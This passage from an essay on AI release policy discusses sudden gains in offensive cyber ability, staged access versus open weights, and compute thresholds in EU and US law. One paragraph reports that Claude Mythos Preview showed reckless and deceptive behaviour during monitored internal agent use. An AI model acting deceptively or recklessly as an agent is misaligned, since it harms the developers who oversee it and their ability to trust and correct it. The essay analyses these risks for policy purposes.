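| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already had considerable ability at these tasks, and most of the newer model's scores are two to four times as high. That is a very large improvement for one generation of models, but the ability did not appear from nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Both models scored zero at the elite level, so success there might look like the next ability to appear suddenly.

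AISI tested three models from one company and none between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in ability, so even steady progress could look like a sudden jump. Successive commercial models also differ in data, design and later training as well as size, so the result can't reveal a threshold in parameters or compute of the kind that Wei and colleagues described in 2022. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as Thesis9 notes.

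The best argument for a change in kind is how the models worked. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do on its ranges before. But earlier ranges had a planted route, so a model could complete them without original research. The harder test may have revealed a skill that weaker models already had in part.

Ability probably improved very quickly, and the pass-or-fail score made the improvement look more abrupt. The NCSC stated its judgement in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That judgement is reasonable for people who defend networks, because they have to deal with completed attacks, whether or not the skill behind them grew smoothly.

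### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws in real software, rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so the failure rate roughly halved.

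Anthropic said when it announced the model that it had not explicitly trained these skills, and attributed them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work independently. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern more widely and regards skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of such improvements.

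The ability is therefore emergent in the sense of being a by-product, but that does not make it unanticipated. Anthropic trains its models to write and repair software, and a programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. The company's existing cyber tests also revealed the ability before release. It would have had no such tests for an ability it hadn't listed. Because the ability is a by-product, the danger is hard to remove, since a developer can't easily remove the skill of attacking software and keep the skill of repairing it.

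Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to a select group of technology and security companies instead of releasing it generally. These companies could test it and repair weaknesses before similar models reached the public. This counts against the simplest version of the argument by Ganguli and colleagues, since a company with strong commercial reasons to sell the model held it back. The prestige motive may have favored withholding it, though, because a company that withholds a model as too dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

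Even before that, Anthropic's own staff used the model. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but did not claim that reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared.

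This case supports gradual release, because monitored use revealed what a short review had missed. It also shows that release happens in stages. A model that works as an agent can do damage inside the company that made it, even if no outside user has discovered the ability.

### Staged access and open weights

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then decides whether to widen access. The developer can also give different users different versions. OpenAI offers the public a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity help, and offers approved security specialists a more permissive version through Daybreak, a programme it monitors. Published test results may describe only one version. OpenAI's cyber scores for Astra, for example, reflect a form of Daybreak access, not the default product.

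With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own computers. The two approaches differ most when someone discovers an unexpected ability after release:

| | Staged access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see how people use the model? | Yes | No |
| Can the developer add a safeguard later? | Yes, for everyone | Only in new copies |
| Can users remove safeguards? | Only by getting round them | Yes, by further training |
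| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | No |
| Can outside researchers examine its parameters? | Only with permission | Yes |

A developer can start with staged access and publish the parameters later, but can't effectively restrict access again after publishing them. This is a strong argument for starting with staged access whenever people are still learning what a model can do. The argument gets stronger over time, because new prompts, tools and training methods keep drawing more capabilities out of a model, including copies people have already downloaded.

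Staged access also has weaknesses. A trial with 50,000 varied conversations has a 92% chance of including at least one example of an ability that shows up once in 20,000. But if all the participants are security companies, they will mostly ask about security, and a surprising skill in chemistry might never come up. The developer also decides who gets the best defensive tools, so a hospital or small firm outside the group may have to wait. Access can also leak to outsiders, and the NCSC partly attributes the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks to illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The other models it mentions are cheap open ones.

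Supporters of open weights reply that openness also helps people discover a model's abilities. Outside researchers can fine-tune an open model and examine its internals, which few auditors can do with a closed one, and they can keep studying it for years without anyone's permission. Most open models are not the most capable available, so the danger from a new one depends on how much it adds to what people can already download.

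Restricting access to a closed model reduces risk less if open models soon match it. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warns that this finding covers progress only up to February 2026 and can't show whether open models will match the later gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start of some months, which helps only if they use the time to repair their systems.

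### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators also have to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and they mostly use training compute. These are the main thresholds in the European Union, California and New York:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10²³, for models that generate language or certain other media | The model probably counts as general-purpose, so its developer must document it |
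| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |

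For comparison, 10²⁵ is about 32 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and 10²⁶ is about 320 times as much. California's law also requires developers to publish a safety framework, but only if their annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, including the revenue test. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

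Model size plays a smaller part. The preamble to the EU AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality. The Commission may also consider the number of parameters when deciding whether a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. None of these laws uses a figure of tens of billions of parameters.

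A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so the duties can apply early enough to affect the release. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Compute is also fairly easy to count, and a high threshold spares small companies and university groups from the duties.

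A less obvious advantage of compute thresholds, and one that matters more for unanticipated abilities, is that they identify models likely to be able to do something new before anyone has named the danger. Testers can then look for new abilities in those models. Under a law that applied only to models that can help to make weapons or break into computers, someone would have to test every model to find out whether the law covered it, and an ability that nobody had named could never trigger the law.

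The EU's Code of Practice makes some use of this advantage. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree that their evaluations will include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This is closer to a search for unknown abilities than anything Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. But the code is voluntary, and it does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough.

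### Capable models below the thresholds

The main objection to these thresholds is that models far below them can now do what once required a much larger model. Qwen3-8B, which solves competition mathematics that was far beyond GPT-3, took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. By the 6*ND* rule, a model with 8 billion parameters would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times as many as Alibaba used, so in practice models of this size will stay below the threshold however capable they become.

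Better methods after pretraining make training compute a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, could therefore perform on such tests like an older type of model trained with twice the threshold amount. Users can improve performance further by letting a model reason for longer, and no law counts that computation towards training compute.

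Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. The EU Act counts compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data as well as for pretraining. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million worth of compute. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

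A fixed threshold can also become too broad. If the compute for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 17 months. More ordinary models will then exceed the lower figure, and regulators may spend much of their time on models that can do nothing new. Raising the threshold would solve that problem but exempt more of the models whose abilities have improved through better training.

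The objection rules out compute as a measure of danger, but it is a much weaker argument against using compute to decide where to look for unexpected abilities. Many small models get their skills from larger ones that came first. If new abilities usually appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold covers the models in which people are most likely to discover them. Once an ability has been discovered, regulators can require a specific test for it in smaller models, including those that anyone can download.
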